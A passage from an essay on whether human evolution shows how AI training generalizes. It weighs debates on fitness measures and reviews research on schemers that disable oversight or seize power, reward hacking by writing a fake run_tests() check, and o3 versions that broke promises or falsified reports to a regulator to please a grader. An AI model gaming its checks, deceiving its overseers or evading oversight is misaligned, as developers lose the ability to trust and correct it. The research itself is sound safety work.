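The result also depends on which extreme we use for comparison. One commenter on Cannell's essay pointed out that people would be much less aligned with selection if nobody cared about biological children and kin, and much more aligned if men spent their life savings to donate sperm. As the commenter says, both statements are true, so people who stress different ones don't really disagree.

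### Explaining the high score

Food, energy, tools and good health are examples of what AI researchers call convergent instrumental goals, which are useful to creatures with almost any aim. Benson-Tilsen regards human population growth as a side effect of technology, and says we can't count obtaining these useful things as a success of alignment.

Suppose a city builds sewers and far fewer of its children die of cholera. The inhabitants might have wanted more grandchildren, healthier workers or a river that didn't stink. The population would grow in each case, so we couldn't tell from its growth which of these they wanted.

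This objection has limits, because sewers help children survive but don't lead people to have them. Population growth shows that people had desires that led to births, and that enough of them looked after the babies. Before reliable contraception, a desire for sex and a willingness to care for the resulting children could have been enough. The growth of those centuries is therefore good evidence that people had both, but weak evidence that they wanted to spread their genes.

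The same problem affects Grace's claim that humanity may last an extremely long time. One commenter on *Have we really forsaken natural selection* replied that people unsurprisingly want to survive and colonize the galaxy, since doing so would be useful for almost any goal. The commenter would be much more optimistic about AI if its designers only needed it to pursue something useful to it anyway. Another commenter said that Grace's essay gives us reason to expect AI systems to become very good at surviving, not to do what people tried to train them to do.

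Cannell answers that the reason for a high score is irrelevant. Selection works the same way whether an animal had many offspring because it wanted them or because it wanted something else. A commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* likewise observed that human genes leave a great many copies without people needing to make that their goal.

A high score is good evidence of past success, but to predict what will happen in new conditions, we need to know the reason for the score. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that aims at red things and reaches every door as long as all the doors are red. We can't tell from its perfect record what it will do when someone paints the doors blue.

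### Children without DNA

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a future in which the desire for children would no longer spread genes. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a technology that replaces the DNA in all of a person's cells with different molecular machinery. It makes the person immune to every illness and extends healthy life, without changing their personality or causing harmful side effects.

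Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many parents would be thrilled to hear that their children had received the treatment. Some people might refuse it at first, but they think almost everyone would eventually accept it if it were cheap and reliable. They take this as evidence that people care about children but hardly about genes. They argue that whenever a technology has offered people more of what they enjoy, such as tasty food or sex without reproduction, people have taken it. Nobody can yet give up their genome for a longer life, but they think it is physically possible.

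Their prediction is plausible. Parents already accept gene therapy for children with severe inherited diseases, though it changes very little of a child's DNA. But nobody has faced the larger choice, and the answer might depend on what the treated children would pass on to their own children, which Yudkowsky and Soares leave open.

The new machinery might store the same inherited information in a different chemical, so a girl with her mother's eyes could still pass them to her own daughter. Or it might use one standard design for everybody, so the parents' genetic information would disappear along with their DNA. Parents who accepted the first version would show that they don't care about DNA as a substance, but only those who accepted the second would show that they don't care about passing on their genetic traits. Fewer parents would probably accept the second, since many want children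 who take after them.

The four measures would also give different results for the treatment. If everyone had it, the population would be at least as large as before and every family line would continue. Allele frequencies would be undefined, because no copies of any human gene would remain. The effect on inclusive fitness would depend on whether relatives who shared information but no DNA still counted as related.

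A commenter on Cannell's essay gave a less exotic example, in which people learn to edit the genes of living humans to get whatever traits they want. If fitness were measured by the number of copies of existing human genes, this outcome would score very low, even though everyone involved might be delighted with it.

### Is a predicted failure evidence?

Cannell's answer to all these futures is that they haven't happened. He objected when Benson-Tilsen said that technology had "temporarily" increased the number of DNA copies, because calling the increase temporary assumes that it will end. In his view, using a predicted human failure to argue that AI will also fail is circular.

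Cannell supports this with Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction. It starts with every theory a computer program could express, gives more weight to simpler ones, then adjusts the weights as observations come in. It never counts its own predictions as observations. If it did, a person using it could predict a disaster, treat the prediction as further evidence for it, and become more certain without learning anything.

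He is right about that. But two theories can fit the past equally well and predict different futures, and we can sometimes tell them apart by what people already say and want. Suppose an employee who has not missed a day in ten years handed in her notice this morning. Her attendance record suggests that she will be at her desk next month, but her manager can already tell from her resignation letter that she probably won't be.

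Benson-Tilsen makes the same point when he replies that "stated and felt intentions count as historical evidence about our intentions". Another commenter argued to Cannell that if developers inspected an AI system's internal workings and found it plotting to kill them, they would have strong evidence of danger even though they were still alive. Cannell agreed that observing such mental states would provide valid evidence.

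After that concession, we can't dismiss evidence about human intentions just because it concerns the future, but we can still ask how good it is. Benson-Tilsen says he is actively hoping and planning to end the conditions in which DNA copies multiply, and he imagines others are too. One commenter said that nearly everyone whose opinion they knew wanted to transcend or end biological life, but admitted that this sample might represent only people involved in AI. Cannell replied that we could have learned little about 2023 from the opinions of people in 1900, and that most people who hope for a posthuman future would find the end of biological life abhorrent.

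Cannell, the leading defender of humanity's record, wants a future that would score badly by one of the disputed measures. He told commenters that people should hope for an eventual break with the aim of being fruitful and multiplying, since otherwise they would do it forever. He accepted that he was somewhat misaligned with a goal of spreading literal DNA, though not completely, because he was about to have a child.

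### Will the success last?

One commenter asked Cannell to choose between two accounts of the human record. In the first, people's evolved drives lead to reproduction only while they live enough like their ancestors and don't have too much power. In the second, those drives are robust enough to keep working whatever people learn to do. Cannell replied by repeating his point about human growth since the ancestral environment ended.

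This favours the second account somewhat, since farming and cities greatly changed people's lives. But the first account also predicts growth until people gain enough power to satisfy their drives without reproducing. For nearly all of the last 10,000 years, people had no cheap and reliable way to do that.

*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a 2025 review of the debate, mentions that our ancestors didn't have video games, hormonal birth control or ice cream. People created these options as their knowledge grew. Greater ability therefore brings people into more unfamiliar situations, where their drives may no longer lead to the old results.

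Some commenters wanted a much stricter test than Cannell's. One said anyone who claims evolution solved alignment must show that the solution would remain stable however capable people became. Another argued that humans are powerful only compared with other things on Earth, so the human example could at most show that alignment is possible for minds of fairly limited power.

Cannell doesn't claim that past success guarantees future success. He thinks it depended partly on there being many people with different desires, because a large population as a whole is usually closer to the average than its most extreme members are. If one medieval person had suddenly taken over the world by magic, he estimates a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on inclusive fitness. He accepts that the remaining 10% to 50% would be a high risk of doom. So even on his view,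 the past is a less reassuring guide to a future in which one person or one AI system has most of the power.

Cannell's confidence about AI depends on how closely the development of future technology resembles evolution, and he gives a reason for expecting a resemblance. His argument is therefore more careful than the optimism described in the discussion of *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. There, a critic summarized another participant's view as the belief that because there has been no sharp left turn yet, there never will be one, though the critic admitted that this summary was uncharitable.

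### What survivors can observe

The human record may also be misleading because, as Cannell admits, only survivors can examine it. Any species that studied its own past would find that it had survived, however rare survival was.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Nick Bostrom uses this selection effect to criticize what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that past success gives us good grounds to expect evolution to keep leading in desirable directions. He objects that much past progress may have been luck. The effect gives this objection some support because it filters the evidence we can have. Bostrom adds that even if past progress was partly inevitable, nothing guarantees that it will continue.

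The effect could explain a large population as well as survival. Suppose a species becomes intelligent on each of 100 planets. If its population dwindles to a million on 99 of them and grows to eight billion on the other, about 99% of the people then alive live on the successful planet. Nearly everyone would therefore see enormous success in their own history, even though it happened on only one planet in 100.

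This example assumes that we should reason as if we were picked at random from all observers, which philosophers dispute. It also doesn't show that success is rare. If success were common, most people would look back on a successful history too, so we can learn little from our own history about how common success is.

Cannell suggests in a footnote that selection effects may also support his case. Successful civilizations might run many simulations of their past, while those that go extinct run none. Most people who seem to live at our stage of history would then be in those simulations. But this argument relies on a guess about what future civilizations will do, which is hard to reconcile with his insistence that only history counts as evidence.

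The effect matters less for Benson-Tilsen's test. A species with no interest in sex or babies would not be around to study itself, but a species could survive whether its members wanted as many descendants as possible or stopped at two. So finding that most people don't try to maximize their descendants still tells us something about human minds.

### One history and many objectives

Even a complete and unbiased history would not settle which objective to use for judging the future. The first three objectives in the table come from the commenter on Cannell's essay who noted that evolution so far fits more than one. The fourth is close to Grace's. Uploading means copying people's minds into computers.

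| Objective | Score so far | Other machinery does DNA's job in every child | Everyone uploads into accurate simulations that include their DNA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies in DNA molecules | High | Zero | Zero |
| Copies in real or accurately simulated DNA | High | Zero | High |
| Copies in DNA or anything that works like it | High | High | High, if simulated DNA works like DNA |
| Anything that persists | High | High | High, if the simulations last |

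All four objectives would have rewarded the same organisms at every step so far, and the commenter said one could keep adding objectives forever.

History can still rule out some objectives. For example, near-equal sex ratios count against fast population growth as the objective. But that test works only because population growth and the spread of individual alleles have favoured different outcomes in the past. It can't help us choose between objectives that have always favoured the same outcomes.

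A commenter on Grace's essay compared this with reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards. The rewards it received in training don't determine what would count as a reward in situations that never arose in training. Similarly, we could describe selection as rewarding genes made of DNA or genes made of any suitable material. People who had replaced their DNA would fail by the first description and succeed by the second, and the commenter didn't think either was the right one.

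Cannell thinks it obvious that the information in DNA matters and the physical molecule doesn't. A posthuman civilization might run simulations of its ancestors, which would preserve that information and multiply it enormously. A critic replied that under a broad enough definition of DNA, almost any future would count as a success for evolution. Another commenter, who counted only physical DNA, concluded that if aligned AI led to a glorious future of uploaded minds and no DNA, evolution would have failed as catastrophically as if AI had killed everyone.

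The commenters disagreed even about the distant past. One asked whether photosynthesis had been a catastrophic failure for evolution, since it filled the air with oxygen and destroyed much of the life of the time. Another said yes, because the score had suddenly dropped to zero for most lineages then alive. The reply was that a dip followed by a great increase in diversity and complexity was hardly a catastrophe. The two sides agreed about what happened, but one scored the lineages that died out and the other scored life as a whole.

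The commenter who listed the objectives didn't think we could choose among them by asking which is reasonable. To learn about AI, we would need to say how we expect people to build it, then choose the objective that plays the most similar part in evolution. The commenter doubted that any of them was similar enough to tell us much.

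## What plays the part of fitness when an AI is trained

Biologists have to infer what natural selection favoured from genes, fossils and family records. AI developers write down the quantity that decides how training changes a model, so anyone who can see their code can look it up. This makes the fitness measure easier to identify for an AI system than for people. But unlike evolution, developers also want things from the system that this quantity may not capture.

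### How training changes a model

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Developers usually train it in two main stages. In the first, it learns to predict text by gradient descent:

1. The model reads part of a text and gives every possible next word a probability.
2. The computer calculates the loss, which is lower the more probability the model gave to the word that actually came next.
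3. For each parameter, the computer works out how much a slight change would raise or lower the loss.
4. It moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then starts again with more text.

If the model gives the right word a probability of 25%, the usual loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. At 50%, the loss falls to 0.69. The loss drives every update in the first stage of training.

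The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model now produces its own answers, and a grader, which is often another program, gives them a score called the reward. The computer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from an AI safety organization, explains that the basic method strengthens each action in proportion to its return, the sum of the rewards from that point on:

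Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, usually 1 or just below it, sets the weight of later rewards. If γ is 0.9 and the only reward is 10 points two steps later, the action's return is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

Most versions also subtract the average reward of the model's answers, so an answer becomes more likely only if it scores above that average. Suppose a model solves a programming problem honestly in 90% of its attempts and cheats in 10%. Honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.5, while cheating always earns 1. Under one simple algorithm, each round of training might multiply the ratio of cheating to honest attempts by 1.05. Cheating would then rise from 10% to 90% of attempts in about 90 rounds.

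Gene A spread by the same arithmetic. Adding 10 points to every reward would not affect the cheating, because only the gap between the two rewards matters. Likewise, a good harvest for everyone leaves allele frequencies unchanged.

### Counterparts of the four measures

Each measure of fitness has a rough counterpart in AI training. The pairings below are my own, though the second is close to a Redwood Research proposal that I describe later.

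| Measure of fitness | Counterpart in AI training | What raises it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual inclusive fitness | The reward a model earns | Answers that the grader scores highly |
| Allele frequency | The strength of one computation inside the model compared with its rivals | Contributing to answers that score above average |
| Lineage survival | Whether developers keep building new models from this one | Being a good basis for the next version |
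| Total population | The number of copies running | Demand from users |

The analogy between natural selection and training is loose. Selection keeps some organisms' genes and discards others', whereas gradient descent usually alters a single model. A model that gets a high reward has no offspring. Instead, training strengthens whatever computations produced the reward, so the second row describes the process most closely.

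Inclusive fitness also counts effects on relatives, and AI training may have a parallel. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* distinguishes a model that pursues reward only in its current training episode from one that pursues reward for a broader self, such as all the models with the same weights. Two copies with the same weights are like identical twins, with a relatedness of 1. If the broader kind of model followed Hamilton's rule, it would give up one point of reward whenever doing so gained a copy more than one point.

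The number of running copies has the weakest connection to what shaped the model. A company could double that number without changing any of the model's parameters. Popularity could still affect later models, for example if the company built its next version from the one that sold best. But that would be selection among a handful of models, while a training run can compare millions of answers. Selection among species likewise has fewer candidates to choose from than selection among individuals.

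### Two ways to draw the analogy

In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Benson-Tilsen treats the criterion that developers apply from day to day as the counterpart of natural selection. He pictures researchers who approve of whatever impressive things their AI does, try to make it useful and patch any bad behaviour they notice. He thinks the AI would eventually reflect what people really want if they could go on doing this forever, but he worries that the process could produce a very powerful AI long before then. Similarly, he says, evolution might make people better at deliberately pursuing fitness if it had enough time.

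He expects the same problem even with a criterion as harmless as imitating people. He thinks an AI that became exceptionally good at imitation would eventually pursue some other goal.

Cannell prefers what he calls the systems-level analogy, in which genetic evolution corresponds to the whole development of AI technology. Both have two levels of learning. A genome specifies a young brain and how it learns, much as a short computer program specifies an untrained network and how it learns. The brain then learns from experience, which corresponds to training setting the network's parameters. Researchers' ideas play the part of genes, but they combine much more freely because one experiment can borrow from many earlier papers. Human intelligence also guides the choice of which ideas to combine. Cannell thinks these differences mainly make the process much faster.

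The two analogies need different measures. Benson-Tilsen compares a mind's aims with the criterion that shaped it, so inclusive fitness or allele frequency suits humans, and reward suits an AI system. Cannell judges the overall result of a long process by the goal of that process. He uses the number of humans as the measure for evolution and what people want as the measure for AI.

Cannell uses a different kind of standard for AI than for evolution. Evolution had no designer, so he uses fitness both as what selection favoured and as the test of whether the result was good. The literal counterpart of eight billion humans would be eight billion running copies of an AI system, which might be wonderful or terrible for people. To reach a reassuring conclusion about AI, he has to replace fitness with human wishes.

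He has some grounds for doing so. Engineers are far better than chance at choosing improvements, and he thinks the same ability helps them filter out dangerous designs. But companies also keep designs because they sell well or score highly in tests. Human wishes guide the process only as far as buyers and engineers can tell whether a system meets them.

Benson-Tilsen's analogy avoids this switch, but we can't use it to judge whether a mismatch is bad. Suppose a company rewards an assistant for flattering users, and the assistant somehow comes to care about telling them the truth. The assistant would be pursuing something other than what it was selected for, and most users would be better off.

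### Many AI systems or one

Cannell doesn't expect every AI system to share human goals. He says a population can be perfectly aligned even if nearly every member is almost completely misaligned, because the members' differences cancel out.

Suppose each AI system pushes a decision one unit in the direction people want, but also has a quirk that is equally likely to push it ten units either way. Each system then pushes either 11 units the right way or 9 units the wrong way. If 10,000 systems have independent quirks, the quirks typically average out to a push of about 0.1 units. The average push across all the systems is therefore close to one unit the right way, even though about half of them push 9 units the wrong way.

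This works only if the quirks are independent. If all 10,000 are copies of the same model, they have the same quirk and are no safer as a group than one copy. Different models can also share quirks if developers train them on similar data with similar graders. The number of running copies is therefore a poor measure of how much protection a large population gives.

Averaging also fails if one system can cause irreversible harm on its own. If each of 10,000 independent systems had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of them would cause one would be less than one in 20,000.

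Cannell accepts that his analogy weakens if the first sufficiently capable AI suddenly takes over the world, though he thinks this is unlikely. He gave the medieval person with magic a 50% to 90% chance of producing a good result. I expect such an AI would have worse odds, because the medieval person would at least have been born with roughly the same desires as everyone else.

### Selection among motives

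Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioral selection model applies the idea of fitness to the motives inside a single AI system. A motive's fitness is its influence on the AI's behaviour in deployment. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that we can make predictions with the model by asking which patterns of thought would lead to actions in training that do most to preserve those patterns.

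The model gives three main answers.

| Kind of motive | What it aims at | Why training keeps it | What it might lead to later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or being kept | It leads to whatever the grader favours | Tampering with the reward |
| Schemer | Some other long-term goal | Earning reward gets it into deployment, where it can gain power | Disabling oversight or taking power |
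| Kludge | A patchwork of things that earned reward, such as flattering users | Each part worked in training | Old habits in new situations, with less ability to carry out unfamiliar plans |

Humans are mostly kludges by this classification, because they have separate desires for food, company, sex and children. The people Yudkowsky imagined, who eat only because reproduction requires food, would be fitness-seekers. A king who fathers heirs only to keep his religion in power would be a schemer, because he spreads his genes as a means to something else.

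All three can be equally fit and behave almost identically in training, so we can't predict from fitness alone which will appear. Redwood Research suggests looking at what else training favours. A fitness-seeker and a schemer each have one goal that applies everywhere, and training may reinforce such a goal more often than a habit that applies only to certain tasks. But a schemer also has to reason that earning reward serves its real goal. If that reasoning never changes what the AI does in training, it may fade or never develop, leaving a fitness-seeker.

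The motives a model starts with can also matter. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning tended to amplify whichever motive was dominant at the start, even though the reward did not require scheming.

Fitness-seekers can aim at different measures. One might want reward for the whole episode, another might want the return on its current action, and a third might want influence in deployment. If the only reward comes at the end of an episode and later rewards aren't discounted, every action's return equals the episode's reward, so training can't separate the first two. The third might sacrifice reward to make sure developers don't discard it.

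Redwood Research describes a test that could distinguish some of the motives an AI system might have. Developers would put the system in a sealed environment and honestly offer it control of its own training. A system that cared only about current reward should set its reward to the maximum if it believed the offer. A system that wanted influence in deployment might behave well for fear that developers would otherwise discard it. If developers kept rejecting systems that failed the test, they might end up with systems that know how to pass it.

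*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges important gaps in the model. Much of what people want comes from culture rather than from selection on their ancestors. AI systems may also change their aims after training, by reflecting on them or learning from one another, and the essay says reflection and deliberation might even be the main cause of their motives. In that case, a motive's fitness during training would be only a starting point.

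### Training with a known objective

Experiments on AI have an advantage over arguments about human evolution. Researchers can read the reward from the code, train a system on it and then change the situation to see what the system pursues.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, worth 10 points, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and went skilfully to the end of the level.

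The researchers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so, but it apparently learned to move to the right instead. Without appealing to evolution, this result supports the argument's conclusion that training on X need not produce a system that pursues X. The agent was a small network playing a simple game, so we can't infer from it how often more capable systems will do the same.

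Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. Developers can use this remedy only if they think of the relevant difference before it causes trouble.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in a maze with keys and locked chests. It needed a key to open each chest and earned a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. The researchers then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless. The agent pursued keys somewhat as humans pursue food, continuing past the point where more keys helped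 it earn rewards.

In both games, the reward matched what the researchers wanted. Developers of language models often can't achieve this, because they have to grade answers with checks that a model can exploit. *SimHack* (2026) studies this problem with a deliberately flawed reward for programming:

r = 0.5 (if the program compiles) + 3 (if it passes the real tests or a weaker check)

In one version, the instructions mention a testing function called run_tests() but don't show it. The model can pass the weaker check by writing its own run_tests() that approves anything. An honest solution and a successful cheat both earn 3.5 points, so a model that aims to solve problems and one that aims to pass checks could have equally good records. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that even a complete training record would not show which answers were correct if it contained no other information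 about correctness.

A high reward can be a poor measure of the result developers care about. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model answered questions about charts but earned reward only for the format of its answers. Its reward rose 4.7-fold while its accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. Judging this model by its reward would be like judging whether people want children by the size of the population.

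Training on a better measure can help. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model to explain which features determined a decision, a task where the quality of an explanation could be calculated exactly. Rewarding that exact score raised the model's score on new cases from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs of 150 steps. When the model was rewarded for listing enough features to determine the decision, it learned to pad its lists, in one case citing eight features where three were enough. When only the final outcome was rewarded, the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps, and its exact score fell to 0.714.

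### Following the grader

These results don't show whether a language model that earns a high reward aims at the task or at the grader's approval. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this by changing what models believed about their graders. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, worked partly with unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had received no safety training.

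Their method uses two copies of the same model. One copy trains on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. The other copy trains on documents in which these preferences are reversed. Both copies then do the same programming tasks. If the first uses single quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the direction of the grader's preference. The gap would be negative if the copies had followed the users' preference instead.

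The researchers set the grader's preference against someone else's because an earlier, simpler test had misled them. When a model learned only one party's preference, it sometimes inferred that others shared it. A model that followed users' preferences could then appear to be following the grader's.

Before testing o3, Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

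They then compared four versions of o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly on average. Their choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everything in the invented documents.

In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its programming task only by breaking that promise. According to one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. According to the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted tasks finished. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

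| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could complete its task by falsifying reports to a regulator.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with rewards for passing tests, and which had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one coding choice in short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for one cheating model, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 points for the other, compared with 2. The invented documents never mentioned this method of cheating, so the models seem to have learned something broader than a single trick. The researchers also cite a November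 2025 paper by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that rewarding unintended behaviour can make models misbehave in other ways.

This is fairly strong evidence that the late version of o3 often acted on its beliefs about the grader, though it comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents might also have changed the models in other ways. For the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because so many of them discussed honesty. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some other purpose.

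In a similar test on people, researchers could convince one group that large families leave the most descendants in the long run and another group that small families do, then ask how many children each person wanted. If people were trying to maximize their fitness, the two groups should give very different answers, but I doubt they would.

If that guess is right, the late version of o3 followed what it thought would score well more closely than people follow fitness. That fits Sotala's suggestion that an AI might keep to a constant criterion better than people do. This is hardly reassuring, though, because the model tried to satisfy its grader instead of doing what it believed its developers wanted.

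| Case | What the designers wanted | What decided which changes to keep | What the result seems to pursue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human evolution | There were no designers | The spread of alleles | Food, company, children and much else |
| CoinRun | Getting the coin | Getting the coin | Going right |
| Late version of o3 | Useful and honest work | The grader's score | Often, whatever it thinks the grader favours |

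The human case can illustrate the kind of mismatch seen in CoinRun, between what selection favoured and what a mind pursues. But natural selection has no designer, whichever measure of fitness we choose, so the human case can't illustrate a mismatch between what designers want and what they reward, which is the main problem with the late version of o3.

### Is evolution the wrong comparison?

Quintin Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that we can learn almost nothing from human evolution about how AI systems will generalize. His objection is about the process, so it applies however we measure fitness.

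Evolution shaped human behaviour indirectly. It selected genomes, which helped build brains, and each brain then learned for decades from its own experience. Pope estimates that even at two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. The brain learns from signals such as pleasure, pain and surprise, none of which measures inclusive fitness. What it learns is lost at death, except what is passed on through culture.

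Gradient descent directly adjusts the parameters that produce an AI system's behaviour. Pope therefore thinks a person's learning within one lifetime is a better comparison than evolution, though still not a very informative one. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, has raised the related objection that people write AI learning algorithms themselves, whereas evolution had to discover the brain's.

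Pope also rejects the usual story that evolution trained humans in one environment and then deployed them in another. A person born today learns in the modern world from the beginning, rather than encountering contraceptives and ice cream with a mind already trained in the ancestral environment. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore more like two separate training runs on different data than like one trained system facing something new. The CoinRun agent was a trained system facing something new, because its training had finished before the researchers moved the coin.

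He compares people who draw lessons from evolution with carmakers who study a rival whose cars sometimes explode. The rival had used landmines as hubcaps, and other carmakers can avoid that particular danger by not doing the same. Similarly, he thinks no sensible developer would build a system that learns a billion times faster than the process supervising it, give it an objective that leaves out human values, and then let it run without intervening.

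I think Pope is right that we can't estimate the risk from AI by asking how badly humans score on inclusive fitness. The human result depended on a long chain from genes to brains to learned desires, and the chain in AI training is much shorter. His objection also weakens Cannell's reassurance, which predicts success from the same history. Cannell's systems-level analogy does have two levels of learning on each side, but developers can inspect a model during training, change its reward or stop the run, while evolution involved no such intervention in a person's education.

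If we accept Pope's comparison, a model's reward is closer to the signals that train a person's brain than to the number of offspring they have. By that measure, someone who loves ice cream is pursuing something their own training rewarded. But many people would refuse a drug they expected to give them overwhelming pleasure, because they care about their families, their work or their health. So even within one lifetime, people can come to value things other than the signal that trained them.

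Pope's objection doesn't rule out the possibility in the weak form of the argument either. In CoinRun, a trained system pursued something other than its reward. The tests on o3 are direct evidence of a different problem, a system following its grader when its developers want something else. Neither example depends on how we score humans. Human evolution adds an example of a much more capable mind with aims other than what selection favoured, but a different process than AI training produced that mind. Experiments on AI systems are much better evidence of how often such mismatches will occur in AI and how serious they will be.
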